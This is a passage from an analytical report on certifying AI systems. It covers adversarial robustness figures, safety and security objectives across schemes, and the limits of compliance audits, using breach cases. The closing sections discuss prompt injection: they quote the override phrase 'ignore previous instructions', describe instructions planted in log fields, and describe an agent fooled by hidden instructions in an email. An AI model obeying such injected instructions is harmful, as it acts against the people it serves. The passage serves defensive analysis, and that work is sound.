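| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

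The most robust model in the first row classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.28% with one, so it gets about one image in four wrong under attack. The task has ten classes, and the attack's changes to the images are hard to see.

Small choices by the tester can change the measured accuracy under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its results are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. This difference is harmless if the reader knows about it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results are particularly sensitive to how testers configure an attack, so a certificate that gives accuracy under attack without the configuration is close to meaningless.

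Certified figures are lower. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report some of the best for Lipschitz networks:

| Images | Allowed distance | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

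A distance of 0.14 allows an attacker to change only 1,296 pixel values by one brightness level each, which is less than 1% of the values in a 224-by-224 colour image. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, so the first rows of the two tables are not comparable. The closest match is on CIFAR-10, where defended models average 76% accuracy under attack at a distance of 0.5 and the LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 56% at 0.42. The models differ, but the 20-point gap gives some idea of how much apparent robustness nobody can yet prove.

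Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, which creates a conflict between objectives. Suppose it lowered the building-site camera's recall by seven percentage points. Every working day, the camera would miss seven more excavators in every 100 to protect against an attack that may never come. A manufacturer could reasonably decide to buy a radar instead.

### Do adversarial guarantees belong in a safety certificate?

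*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), an ETH Zurich master's thesis that appeared online in 2024, argues that they do not, at least for now. Its main example is a camera used to work out an aircraft's position on a runway.

Developers train a model to have a low average error on inputs drawn independently from one distribution. Adversarial inputs break that assumption because someone constructs them. Valentin argues that a certifier who assumes there is no attacker can ignore such inputs, since they hardly ever arise naturally. If there may be an attacker, Valentin would first restrict access to the model, its training data and the sensor.

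Valentin has three objections to formal guarantees. First, the guarantees cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If each of *d* pixel values may change by 0.1 either way, the protected region is at most 0.2*ᵈ* of the whole space, which is about one ten-millionth for only ten values. Second, the shape of the protected region suits the mathematics better than it suits real disturbances or attacks. Third, the guarantees require too much computation. In a 2021 competition, programs had up to five minutes per input, and one of the image networks they checked was ten to a thousand times smaller than those in normal use. Valentin considers empirical defences useful but sees no reasonable general requirement that a certifier could set for them.

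The volume argument is weak. Nearly all possible pictures look like static that no camera would record, and Valentin concedes in a footnote that the protected share of realistic pictures may not shrink as fast. A certificate that a network calculates for each new picture does not need to cover all possible pictures in advance. The objection about computing time is also weaker now, because Hu and colleagues certify networks with up to two billion parameters, though at modest accuracy.

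The objection about shape has held up much better, and the successful physical attacks that Valentin cites support it. Researchers have fooled vision systems by attaching printed patches to objects, and in 2018 Eykholt and colleagues showed that altered objects can keep fooling a system as the viewpoint, distance and resolution change. Others have fooled systems that process video. Such alterations are far outside the radius of any certificate in the table above, so a proof against tiny pixel changes would have made those systems almost no safer.

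But the same experiments are a reason not to leave attacks out of certification altogether. They show that an attacker needs access only to something in the camera's view, not to the sensor or the computer. Keeping the model secret helps less than Valentin hopes when a manufacturer starts from a public detector and public images, as the builders of the demonstration camera did. Valentin concludes that certifiers cannot completely ignore the possibility of such attacks, while mentioning work by researchers who have doubted that they matter to a moving vehicle.

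The argument is more persuasive for some sites than others. An airport controls who can paint things beside a runway, so access restrictions may prevent most attacks there, but anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. For products in public places, a certifier would do better to ask for attack tests with physical objects than for a certified radius. Valentin is right that no single requirement would suit every product, but a scheme can set one for a particular product. For the building-site camera, it could require testers who know the detector and its defences to spend a stated number of weeks trying to hide a truck with printed patterns, at distances from which the machine still has time to stop.

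## Why the number and form of objectives differ

The same work can fall under different objectives. Testing whether printed patterns can hide a truck from a camera counts as reliability work in the Swiss CertAInty scheme, while the EU AI Act treats such an attack as a cybersecurity problem. Some schemes also count objectives, while others count criteria, requirements or commitments. In the table below, only numbers in the same row are comparable.

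| Scheme | Where the lines run | Reliability | Safety | Cybersecurity | Usual form | Where adversarial inputs go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertAInty | Three separate areas | 36 | 2 | 5 | Process, document or test | Attack tests under reliability, adversarial training under cybersecurity |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Reliability covers the AI component; safety and security share the system around it | 11 | 6 | 3, plus 1 shared with safety | Target ranges for reliability; documents and access rules for security | Mainly reliability |
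| European aviation guidance | Learning assurance, safety assessment and information security | 54 | 3 | 3 | Process steps, with tests and error rates | Tests under learning assurance, threats under security |
| Road-vehicle standards | Separate documents for safety and cybersecurity | Not countable | Not countable | Not countable; UN Regulation 155 lists 67 examples | Risk limits for safety; feasibility ratings for attacks | No clear place |
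| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together; safety mainly in Article 9 | 2 paragraphs | A separate article | 1 paragraph | General duty without a number | Cybersecurity |
| AIUC-1 | Safety means preventing harmful output | 4 | 12 | 9 | Safeguards and documents, some outside tests | Cybersecurity |
| EU code of practice | Safety concerns what a model does, security who can take it | None | 1 commitment | 1 commitment | Process and documents, with evaluations | Safety, if they draw out dangerous answers |
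| Common Criteria | Cybersecurity only | None | None | Varies by product | Minimum effort for any attack that works | Only if the product's security target includes them |

The ratio of reliability to security objectives is 18 to 1 in the aviation guidance, about 7 to 1 in CertAInty and just under 4 to 1 in the Fraunhofer catalogue. AIUC-1, by contrast, has fewer than half as many reliability requirements as security requirements. A good explanation of these differences has to account for AIUC-1 as well as the Swiss figures.

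The first three schemes all put attack tests under reliability, but these choices were not independent, because the Swiss team drew on the other two schemes.

### Does measurement multiply objectives?

A tester can add noise to an image, measure the accuracy, and repeat this with blur or snow. Each disturbance can become an objective, so an area that is easy to measure might end up with more of them. The Swiss scheme fits this explanation, though the link is an inference. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues state that reliability was easier to automate than some other areas, but they do not give this as the reason for its 36 objectives.

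The aviation guidance fits this explanation less well than its 54 objectives suggest. Many of the objectives exist because a model goes through many stages, from planning to installation on the aircraft, whether or not a stage produces a numerical result.

The Fraunhofer catalogue contradicts the explanation that easier measurement leads to more objectives. In the catalogue, 13 of the 31 reliability measures require a test, compared with 8 of the 32 for safety and security, yet the two dimensions have almost the same number of criteria. AIUC-1 is consistent with the explanation, since replies from a language model are hard to score and the standard has only four reliability requirements. Overall, ease of measurement explains the form of objectives better than their number.

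### Work left to other standards

The safety of a machine that uses AI also depends on conventional parts such as brakes, for which engineers already have standards. A certification scheme for AI can therefore leave much of the safety work to other standards and assessments. Poretschkin and colleagues state that existing standards should cover the conventional software around the AI component. EASA adds its three safety objectives to an aircraft safety assessment that the applicant must already carry out, and the AI specification for road vehicles leaves hazard analysis to older standards.

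AIUC had little to delegate safety to, because no long-established safety standard covers what a complaints agent may say to a customer. This may be why AIUC-1 has 12 safety requirements. Both this explanation and the idea that the Swiss team delegated safety are inferences. The Fraunhofer catalogue is again a partial exception, because it delegates conventional safety work but still has six criteria for functional safety, more than for any other risk area in the two dimensions.

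Cybersecurity objectives also draw on existing documents. A railway specification by CENELEC (2023) leaves out functional safety and adds only the requirements that arise from threats, based on an existing series of standards for industrial systems. EASA refers applicants to a published list of security controls instead of writing its own.

But borrowing from other standards does not always produce a short list. The draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act leaves conventional security to other standards and still has 25 subclauses on five kinds of problem. AIUC-1 repeats work that other standards cover. The vendor Aguardic classes three of AIUC-1's nine security requirements as ordinary infrastructure security, most of which a company with a SOC 2 report already has. The Swiss security objectives also cover access control and availability, which are standard information security subjects,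 so borrowing alone does not explain why there are only five of them.

A buyer can accept a low count that results from delegation, but should ask to see the other certificate.

### Can an open-ended threat only be a process?

Because nobody can list every future attack, a security objective might have to prescribe a process, such as identifying threats, reducing them and checking the result. EASA's three security objectives do this, and UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider relevant risks beyond its 67 examples. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues add that the likelihood of an attack attempt cannot be meaningfully measured, partly because an attacker's motivation can change. If so, a limit such as one successful attack per million hours would be meaningless.

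The Common Criteria use another kind of threshold, a minimum score for an attacker's effort, which requires no estimate of how often people will attack. Safety also involves open-ended risks. ISO 21448 requires car engineers to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, yet it still requires a criterion of acceptable risk.

Security objectives rarely contain a failure rate because the threat is open-ended. This does little to explain how many objectives there are, since an author can write the same process as one objective or as ten.

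### How finely authors divide, and what they write first

EASA's main safety objective, SA-01, has nine means of compliance. If each were a separate objective, the guidance would have 11 safety objectives instead of 3, but applicants would have no extra work. AIUC-1 separates preventing hallucinations from testing for them. The Swiss scheme divides human oversight much more finely than reliability.

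All the schemes with comparable counts support the view that the numbers are partly a convention. But convention doesn't explain why authors divide one area more finely than another. In the Swiss scheme, for example, reliability has about six times as many means of compliance as cybersecurity. Few scheme authors discuss how finely they divide objectives, so the explanation from convention is also mostly inference.

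The order of drafting is better documented, but it cannot fully explain the differences, because human oversight was added late to the Swiss scheme and still has the most objectives.

The AI Act's standards show the effect of drafting order more clearly, because the cybersecurity draft is far ahead of the work on accuracy and robustness. A reader who counted clauses today could conclude that the EU cares far more about cybersecurity than about accuracy, but might conclude the opposite in a year or two.

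Differences in what the assessor examines probably explain more than any of these reasons alone. CertAInty and the aviation guidance concentrate on a model that becomes part of a larger system, which other rules often cover. AIUC-1 concerns a finished service that interacts with customers, and the Common Criteria concern a product's defences. This explanation is tentative because it is inferred from eight cases, several of which borrow from each other.

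### What a count leaves out

Suppose the maker of the building-site camera has to meet ten narrow reliability objectives and one broad security objective. The person-days below are invented.

| Work | Objectives | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Choose metrics, set a target and justify both | 3 | 6 |
| Test under noise, blur, rain, snow, fog and camera tilt | 6 | 9 |
| Compare the model's stated confidence with its results | 1 | 3 |
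| **Reliability in total** | **10** | **18** |
| Show that someone who knows the detector cannot easily hide a vehicle from it | 1 | 90 |

The six disturbance tests take little work because one program can run them all with different settings. For the security objective, the maker spends 5 person-days on the threat analysis, 60 on attacks by two specialists over six weeks, and 25 on retraining the detector and repeating the attacks. This one security objective takes five times as much work as ten reliability objectives.

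The cost of meeting different requirements is also uneven in real schemes. According to Aguardic, the quarterly outside tests are the most expensive part of complying with AIUC-1, and only 6 of the 49 requirements in the January 2026 version call for them.

Evaluation effort is also a poor guide to importance. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), the security engineer Ross Anderson reports that the US drug regulator budgets about half a day of engineering effort per medical device, for a review of paperwork. Anderson estimates that one such device, the infusion pump, kills about as many people as cars do. Anderson and colleagues had two person-weeks, roughly 20 times as long, to help evaluate a burglar alarm for homes and small shops.

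### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

If the areas are so hard to separate, a scheme could combine them. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argue that treating safety and security as separate disciplines is becoming untenable. Safety systems now use ordinary hardware, software and networks, and the "air gap" that supposedly isolates them often does not exist. *Security-informed safety* (2023), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores the impact of security.

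Bloomfield and colleagues go through the safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump and show that the hazards stay the same, but their likelihood changes once someone may cause them deliberately.

| Claim in the safety case | What an attacker changes |
|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | The case must state who might attack and with what resources, and consider whether leaked design details would help them |
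| It will remain adequate | Protection weakens as attackers improve, which may shorten the device's useful life |
| The delivered device is equivalent to the evaluated one | The supply chain becomes much more important |
| The maker has dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | The maker must consider whether a development tool could insert malicious code or deliberately hide a fault |

The third claim is especially relevant to AI because the camera an assessor tested and the one that arrives on the building site may look identical but contain different model weights.

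Attackers can also defeat backups that safety engineers consider independent. Suppose the camera misses one vehicle in 100 and the radar independently misses one in 100, so that both miss the same vehicle one time in 10,000. If both devices get updates from the same server, an attacker who controls it can disable both. If this happened for one approaching vehicle in 1,000, the combined failure rate would rise from 1 to about 11 in 10,000. An analysis of random failures alone would not reveal this, though a joint analysis would still rely on a guess about how often an attacker controls the server.

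Several methods analyse accidents and attacks together. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, review some of them:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | Adds security to STPA, an established way of analysing hazards | Helped most at the concept stage of a car project and was not sufficient alone |
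| SAHARA | Safety and security specialists brainstorm together, using set prompts | Takes much time and assumes that everyone in the room is competent |
| Fault and attack trees | Show how random failures and deliberate acts combine to cause harm | Struggle with dependencies, such as the shared update server |

Johnson and Kelly also find it unclear how to include new information about threats without reanalysing the whole system. Several major security patches may appear before that analysis is finished. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after updates to safety-related components, and when new threats emerge. This advice is sensible, but it requires an analysis quick enough to repeat.

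### When a security patch voids a safety approval

Amorim and colleagues describe the ideal safety-critical system as one that nobody changes after deployment, but a secure system may need an update the day after it goes into use. Anderson recalls that makers used to patch phones every month, whereas they tested cars thoroughly before sale and did not patch them afterwards. Cars are now online, so they need patches too.

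A patch can invalidate the evidence behind a safety approval. An engineer quoted by Ladkin (2016) in *Partly Off Topic* says that "changing the software changes the system and recertification is therefore necessary". According to *Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), even a minor change to the code can trigger a complete rebuild that alters the program file in many places, which complicates retesting.

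Suppose the building-site machine has a security flaw and retesting the patch takes three months. If there is a 2% chance each month that someone exploits the flaw, the chance over the three months is about 6%. If installing the patch without retesting has a 0.5% chance of causing an equally serious braking fault, the maker should install it at once. But if the monthly chance of an attack is only 0.1%, the chance over three months is about 0.3% and waiting is safer. The decision depends on the monthly chance of an attack, which is the hardest of these figures to estimate.

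There are several ways to reduce the conflict:

- *Minimal Binary Patching* describes an experiment that changes only the affected bytes, so that engineers have less to retest.
- Engineers can keep the safety function in separate software, so that a security patch does not touch it.
- Red Hat, which has a commercial interest in Linux for cars, proposes continuous safety certification, because certificates now apply to one specific configuration.
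- For the Common Criteria, jtsec proposes evaluating how a developer makes and distributes updates, and whether the product can apply them securely.

None of these solves the problem for a retrained model, because retraining can change every weight. The maker can at least disconnect the machine or restrict its use until the tests are finished. The engineer quoted by Ladkin also notes that patching is only one way to manage a known vulnerability.

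Safety and security conflict in other ways. An emergency password lets a technician reach a machine quickly, but Zhao points out that it also gives attackers a way in. Stopping is usually the safe response to a doubtful signal, but guidance from the University of York warns that false data could make an autonomous vehicle brake in the middle of a junction. Safety engineers like widely used components because their faults are well known, but Amorim and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit one flaw wherever the component is used.

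### Separate work with fixed points of contact

These conflicts are a reason for the specialists to talk to each other, but not necessarily to share one list of objectives. Johnson and Kelly recommend that safety and security teams do their assurance work separately and exchange information about risks at fixed points. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams and could not attend every safety meeting. A single risk score for both safety and security would also lose information about uncertainty.

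Confidentiality is another reason to keep safety and security files separate. Safety engineers value openness, but Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can show attackers the system's weaknesses. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) notes that companies treat threat analyses as sensitive. A merged file would either withhold information that safety reviewers need or reveal information that the security team wants to protect.

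Separating the safety and security teams also carries a risk. Johnson and Kelly observe that the two teams' models of a system drift apart over time. Recent guidance tries to prevent this without fully merging safety and security work. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) coordinates existing safety and security work on industrial control systems instead of creating a completely new lifecycle. Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club built on Johnson and Kelly's framework, and its *Security Informed Safety* (2025) explains how to structure a combined safety and security argument.

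AI schemes already include some of the necessary links between objectives. The Fraunhofer catalogue requires applicants to consider, when summarising the remaining reliability risks, whether safety and security measures help prevent or reduce the component's errors. If the reliability measures pass a detected error to the surrounding system, applicants must examine functional safety even when the safety and security dimension has a low rating. The Jira program used for the Swiss scheme can also record dependencies between objectives.

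A certifier could make links between safety and security objectives compulsory. For the building-site camera, the safety objective "the radar stops the machine if the camera fails" would depend on the security objective "nobody can tamper with the update server". If someone broke into the server, the certifier would have to reassess the safety objective as well, even if the radar still passed all its tests.

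## Adversarial threats and the limits of compliance checks

Linking the radar's safety objective to the security of the update server protects the building site only if someone thought of the update server. An attacker who gets in through a technician's laptop may not violate either objective. Critics of security certification generalise this into an argument that compliance with a list cannot settle whether a system is secure:

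1. A list of objectives covers the threats its authors knew about.
2. Attackers look for weaknesses that the list leaves out.
3. A certificate covers one version of a system on one date.
4. The applicant usually proposes which attackers and which parts of the system the assessor considers.
5. An applicant who needs to pass works towards the test, not against the threat.
6. A system can therefore meet every objective and still be easy to attack.

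The conclusion is only about what can happen, so it is true if just one or two of these claims are. It doesn't show that certified systems are usually easy to attack, or that they are no harder to attack than uncertified ones. Those are empirical questions, and ordinary cybersecurity has had certificates long enough to provide some evidence.

### Attacks that are not on the list

Lists of AI threats are long and still incomplete. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They leave out the specific instructions and tools attackers use because these are too numerous and change too quickly to be worth cataloguing. They also find that older lists each cover only part of the field.

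Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding other lists inadequate, but a small manufacturer had the same problem. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that monitors computers for attacks and uses a language model to choose the response. The team applied three standard methods for identifying threats, but none covered manipulated prompts or unsafe actions by the model, so they took those from a fourth source.

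The best reply is an objective that requires a search for threats instead of naming them, as EASA and UN Regulation 155 do. The manufacturer's experience partly supports this. A team required to apply only the three methods would have missed the AI threats. The manufacturer's team found them because it kept looking, although it found them on another list. An assessor can easily confirm that a search took place, but must know the field well to judge whether it was good.

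Reporting duties help keep lists of known vulnerabilities up to date. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026. Reporting doesn't protect the first victim, but later buyers may get a warning or a fix.

Attackers often don't need to find a weakness that a compliance checklist omits, because they can exploit one that it covers but the company hasn't fixed. In August 2022, attackers took personal data on 82,946 people from Advanced, a company that supplies software to British health and care providers. Britain's data protection regulator, ICO (2025), found that they had probably gained full control of the network through Zerologon, a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two years earlier. Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certification scheme for basic security, requires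 companies to install such patches within 14 days, but Advanced could not show that it had installed this one.

### One version on one date

Companies that handle card payments have to meet PCI DSS, a security standard set by the card brands. Target's finance chief, Mulligan (2014), told the Senate in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* that the American retailer passed its assessment in September 2013 after meeting about 300 requirements. On 12 November, intruders got into Target's systems with a heating and ventilation contractor's login details, and they later stole data on about 40 million payment cards. Target's systems detected some of this activity, and its security staff looked at it. An assessor can confirm that a company has systems to detect intrusions and staff to monitor them, but not that the staff will make the right decision during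 an attack.

Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) explains that a pass means only that assessors found no evidence of non-compliance during the assessment, which typically takes a week or two. At interim checks in 2016, 44.6% of companies no longer had every control in place. The following year's report put the figure at 47.5%, according to the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the payment card security standard.

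Such figures are possible even when lapses are rare. If a company meets each of 300 requirements 99% of the time, and lapses are independent, it meets all 300 at once only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

Certification schemes use expiry dates and repeated tests, which are a real improvement when systems degrade slowly. If a weakness appears at a random time and the next test is certain to find it, it stays open for an average of six months with yearly tests and about six weeks with quarterly tests.

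Scheduled testing does nothing against a fast attack. LiteLLM, software that connects applications to more than 100 AI models, stated on its website that it had SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification, according to TechInformed. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions that collected passwords and access keys. They were available for about 40 minutes, so no realistic testing schedule would have caught them. The company traced the breach to a compromised security scanner in its build process, a kind of tool that checklists encourage. The case is weak evidence about the two standards themselves, because Delve, the compliance firm that reportedly handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, has been accused of issuing fake reports. Delve denies this and says that independent auditors issue the final reports.

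A certificate that lapses when the system changes would suit AI better than one with only an expiry date, since vendors can switch models between tests. The scheme would then have to define what counts as a change. Verizon gives the example of a company that separates card data from the rest of its network but has no process for checking the separation after someone installs a new Wi-Fi router. For the furniture shop's complaints agent, relevant changes would include a new model, tool, data source or set of instructions. A supplier that makes such changes every week would rarely hold a valid certificate. The scheme would probably have to allow small changes after an automatic retest, which would give suppliers a reason to classify their changes as small.

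### The applicant's threat model

The breach at Advanced also shows how much the value of a certificate depends on its scope. Advanced had Cyber Essentials Plus, the independently tested version of the scheme, for its corporate network but not for the health and care network that the attackers entered. Within that network, two applications that processed about 95% of the personal data required a second login step, but the attackers came in through a part that didn't and reached everything. A certificate for those two applications would have been accurate and covered nearly all the data without ruling out this attack.

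Koutidis and colleagues call the product boundary their most consequential decision. They excluded their customers' operating systems and log sources, which is reasonable because they don't control them. But the language model acts on alerts drawn from those logs, and outsiders can often write to a log, for example by typing an instruction into a username field. The team listed prompt manipulation as a threat, but a less careful manufacturer could draw the same boundary and overlook malicious input that comes in through the logs.

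A certification scheme can set the threat model itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) designed Cyber Essentials around an attacker on the internet who uses publicly known tools. When people proposed extra controls, the NCSC asked whether each would make a tangible difference against that attacker, and it kept the original five: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and updates. Buyers can compare certificates because all applicants are assessed against the same assumed attacker.

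The drawback is that the scheme does not cover other attackers. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the British government, states that the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, nevertheless promises help against "almost all cyber threats". That may be true of the number of attacks, since most are crude, but it would mislead a company facing a determined attacker.

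This reply works, and AI schemes could copy it. The certificate for the building-site camera, for instance, could specify an attacker who uses printed patterns. Applicants would still choose the scope, so a certificate should list what it leaves out as prominently as what it covers.

### Working towards the test

Most of the gaps Koutidis and colleagues found in their own product were in documentation. A control existed, but nobody had approved the policy or filed the evidence. Closing such gaps makes a product easier to audit and may help the next engineer, but it does little to make the product harder to attack. Verizon observes that companies tend to lose focus once they have passed a compliance check.

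Assessors, like laboratories that applicants pay, can gain business by being fast and lenient. *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), a newspaper investigation, looked at Trustwave, the firm that had assessed Target. A former employee said that bonuses depended on how many assessments people completed. The head of Heartland, a payment processor, said that Trustwave had overlooked one of Heartland's data centres. Trustwave declined to comment.

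Independent attack teams are a strong response if they choose their own attacks and don't announce them, because an applicant can then prepare only by making the system harder to attack in general. But the applicant still has to fix the weaknesses the teams find. Some penetration tests at Advanced had revealed weaknesses that the attackers later exploited. ICO (2025) fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million for a breach affecting more than 6 million people, and advised organisations to share penetration-test findings internally so that they can fix problems everywhere they occur. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the regulator was particularly scathing about weaknesses that persisted after Capita knew of them.

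A certification scheme can deal with a weakness by withholding the certificate until a retest shows that the weakness is gone. This condition is easy to apply for a missing patch but much harder for a learned model.

### Does baseline certification reduce harm?

Insurance data give the most direct evidence of how often certified companies have security incidents compared with others. Pye Tait Consulting report that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The government's overview page now gives a figure of 92%.

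However, careful firms may be the ones that certify, and they would make fewer claims anyway. In a hypothetical example of how large this selection effect could be, 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and the certificate has no effect.

| | Careful firms among the certified | Careful firms among the uncertified | Claims per 1,000 certified | Claims per 1,000 uncertified | Apparent reduction |
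|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong selection | 90% | 10% | 19 | 91 | 79% |
| Mild selection | 60% | 40% | 46 | 64 | 28% |

Strong selection alone could produce nearly all of the 80%, and there is reason to suspect that selection is substantial. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations held a certificate in early 2024, so certified firms are an unusual group. Users in Pye Tait Consulting's survey also said they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme (average ratings from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10). The evaluators warn that these firms may have been more security-minded from the start, or may rate themselves too favourably.

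Other evidence suggests that the controls themselves help. About 35% of users certified mainly because government contracts required it, which is a weaker sign of carefulness than certifying voluntarily. A large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80%. The firms did not select themselves for certification, though the company may have made other changes at the same time.

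Technical studies avoid the selection problem by testing whether the controls deal with particular weaknesses. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 analysis in which the controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses open to attack from the internet, none of which was dealt with without them. They also cite a 2019 study that found 137 weaknesses in 20 small and medium-sized companies. The controls dealt fully with 69% of these and partly with another 29%. Both studies used known weaknesses, so they cannot show how well the controls deal with new ones.

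The combined evidence makes it likely that the controls prevent a substantial share of common attacks. An estimate of 80% for what the certificate itself adds is probably too high, and 92% is even more so. Pye Tait Consulting did not measure attacks directly, because attacks can be rare and companies may not disclose them.

The payment-card evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study* (Dissent, 2010) reported Verizon's finding that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant. By 2017, Verizon had investigated nearly 300 card breaches over seven years, and none of the companies was fully compliant at the time.

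This result arises partly because investigators look for compliance gaps after a breach, and if full compliance is as fragile as the 5% figure suggests, they will nearly always find one. For that reason, Target expected investigators to find it non-compliant even though it had passed in September. The claim that no compliant company has suffered a breach is therefore almost impossible to refute. Buyers also can't use it, because they see last year's certificate and not the current state of the controls.

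The list of companies breached soon after a pass is also weaker evidence of poor assessment than it seems. Trustwave had passed Target and at least six other companies that were later breached, but it had carried out thousands of assessments. If it did 3,000, and 1% of companies were breached each year however good the assessor, about 7 or 8 would be breached within three months of passing. The overlooked data centre is better evidence of poor work than the number of breaches. Heartland's chief executive did not think even a proper assessment would have prevented the theft.

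### Weaknesses without a complete fix

Most of this evidence concerns weaknesses that have a fix. Installing the patch for Zerologon removes that flaw, and an assessor can check whether a company has installed it. Developers can also prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, by sending their own commands and the user's text to the database separately, and an assessor can check for this too.

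Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a language model reads instructions and data as one sequence. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". Developers can mark the data, train the model to prioritise real instructions or try to detect attacks, but these measures only lower the risk. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

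Image classifiers have a similar problem, as the defences that failed against adaptive attacks show. An objective such as "the applicant has mitigated adversarial inputs" therefore cannot be assessed with a clear yes or no. No honest applicant can pass if the assessor takes it to mean that the weakness is gone, but nearly every applicant can pass if it means only that they have taken some measures.

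The findings on Cyber Essentials apply best to the ordinary computers around a model. Patches and access controls make it harder to steal model weights or tamper with an update server, and the LiteLLM attack went through conventional software. There is no comparable evidence that a baseline certificate reduces successful attacks on the model itself, and it would be wrong to cite the 80% figure as such evidence.

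### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Objectives can still be precise if they concern the consequences of a successful attack. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, whatever the model decides. One rule is that a model handling text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. After reading a customer's email, the shop's agent could then look up that customer's order and request a refund, but not approve one.

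An assessor can check this in the program's code without knowing any particular attack. Suppose the shop instead lets the agent pay refunds of up to £50, with a total limit of £1,000 a day. Even if every hidden instruction succeeds, the shop loses at most £1,000 a day through refunds. A checklist becomes useful again because the shop can list everything the agent is able to do, even though nobody can list every possible message.

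This is the best of the replies, and it is consistent with EASA's advice to build systems that fail safely under unforeseen attacks. However, an agent that can't approve refunds saves the shop less work. The approach also works only if other software can intervene between the model's output and the harm. If a model explains to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, the text itself is the harm, and a filter that reads the text may be open to the same kinds of attack as the model. An approved list of actions doesn't always help either. In the monitoring product, the software runs only commands from such a list, but a manipulated model could perhaps direct a permitted command at the wrong computer.

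David C adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Certification schemes rarely include such a direct warning. They could require the applicant to state the worst outcome of a successful attack and refuse a certificate if that outcome is unacceptable, however good the defences look.

Such a requirement calls for an argument more than a list. In a safety case for the building site, the applicant might claim that the machine will not hit a vehicle even if someone fools the camera. This claim holds only if the radar detects the vehicle, the machine stops in time and nobody has disabled the radar. If the argument omits one of these conditions, its conclusion doesn't follow, and a competent assessor has a fair chance of noticing, whereas an entry missing from a list is easy to overlook.

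However, the applicant also writes the argument, and fluent writing can hide a weak assumption. Assessors may be reluctant to reject a document only because it fails to convince them. A scheme could make rejection easier by requiring the applicant to state what finding would defeat each claim, and having an independent team look for it. For the radar, that finding might be a single vehicle, at any angle and in any weather, that it fails to detect at stopping distance.
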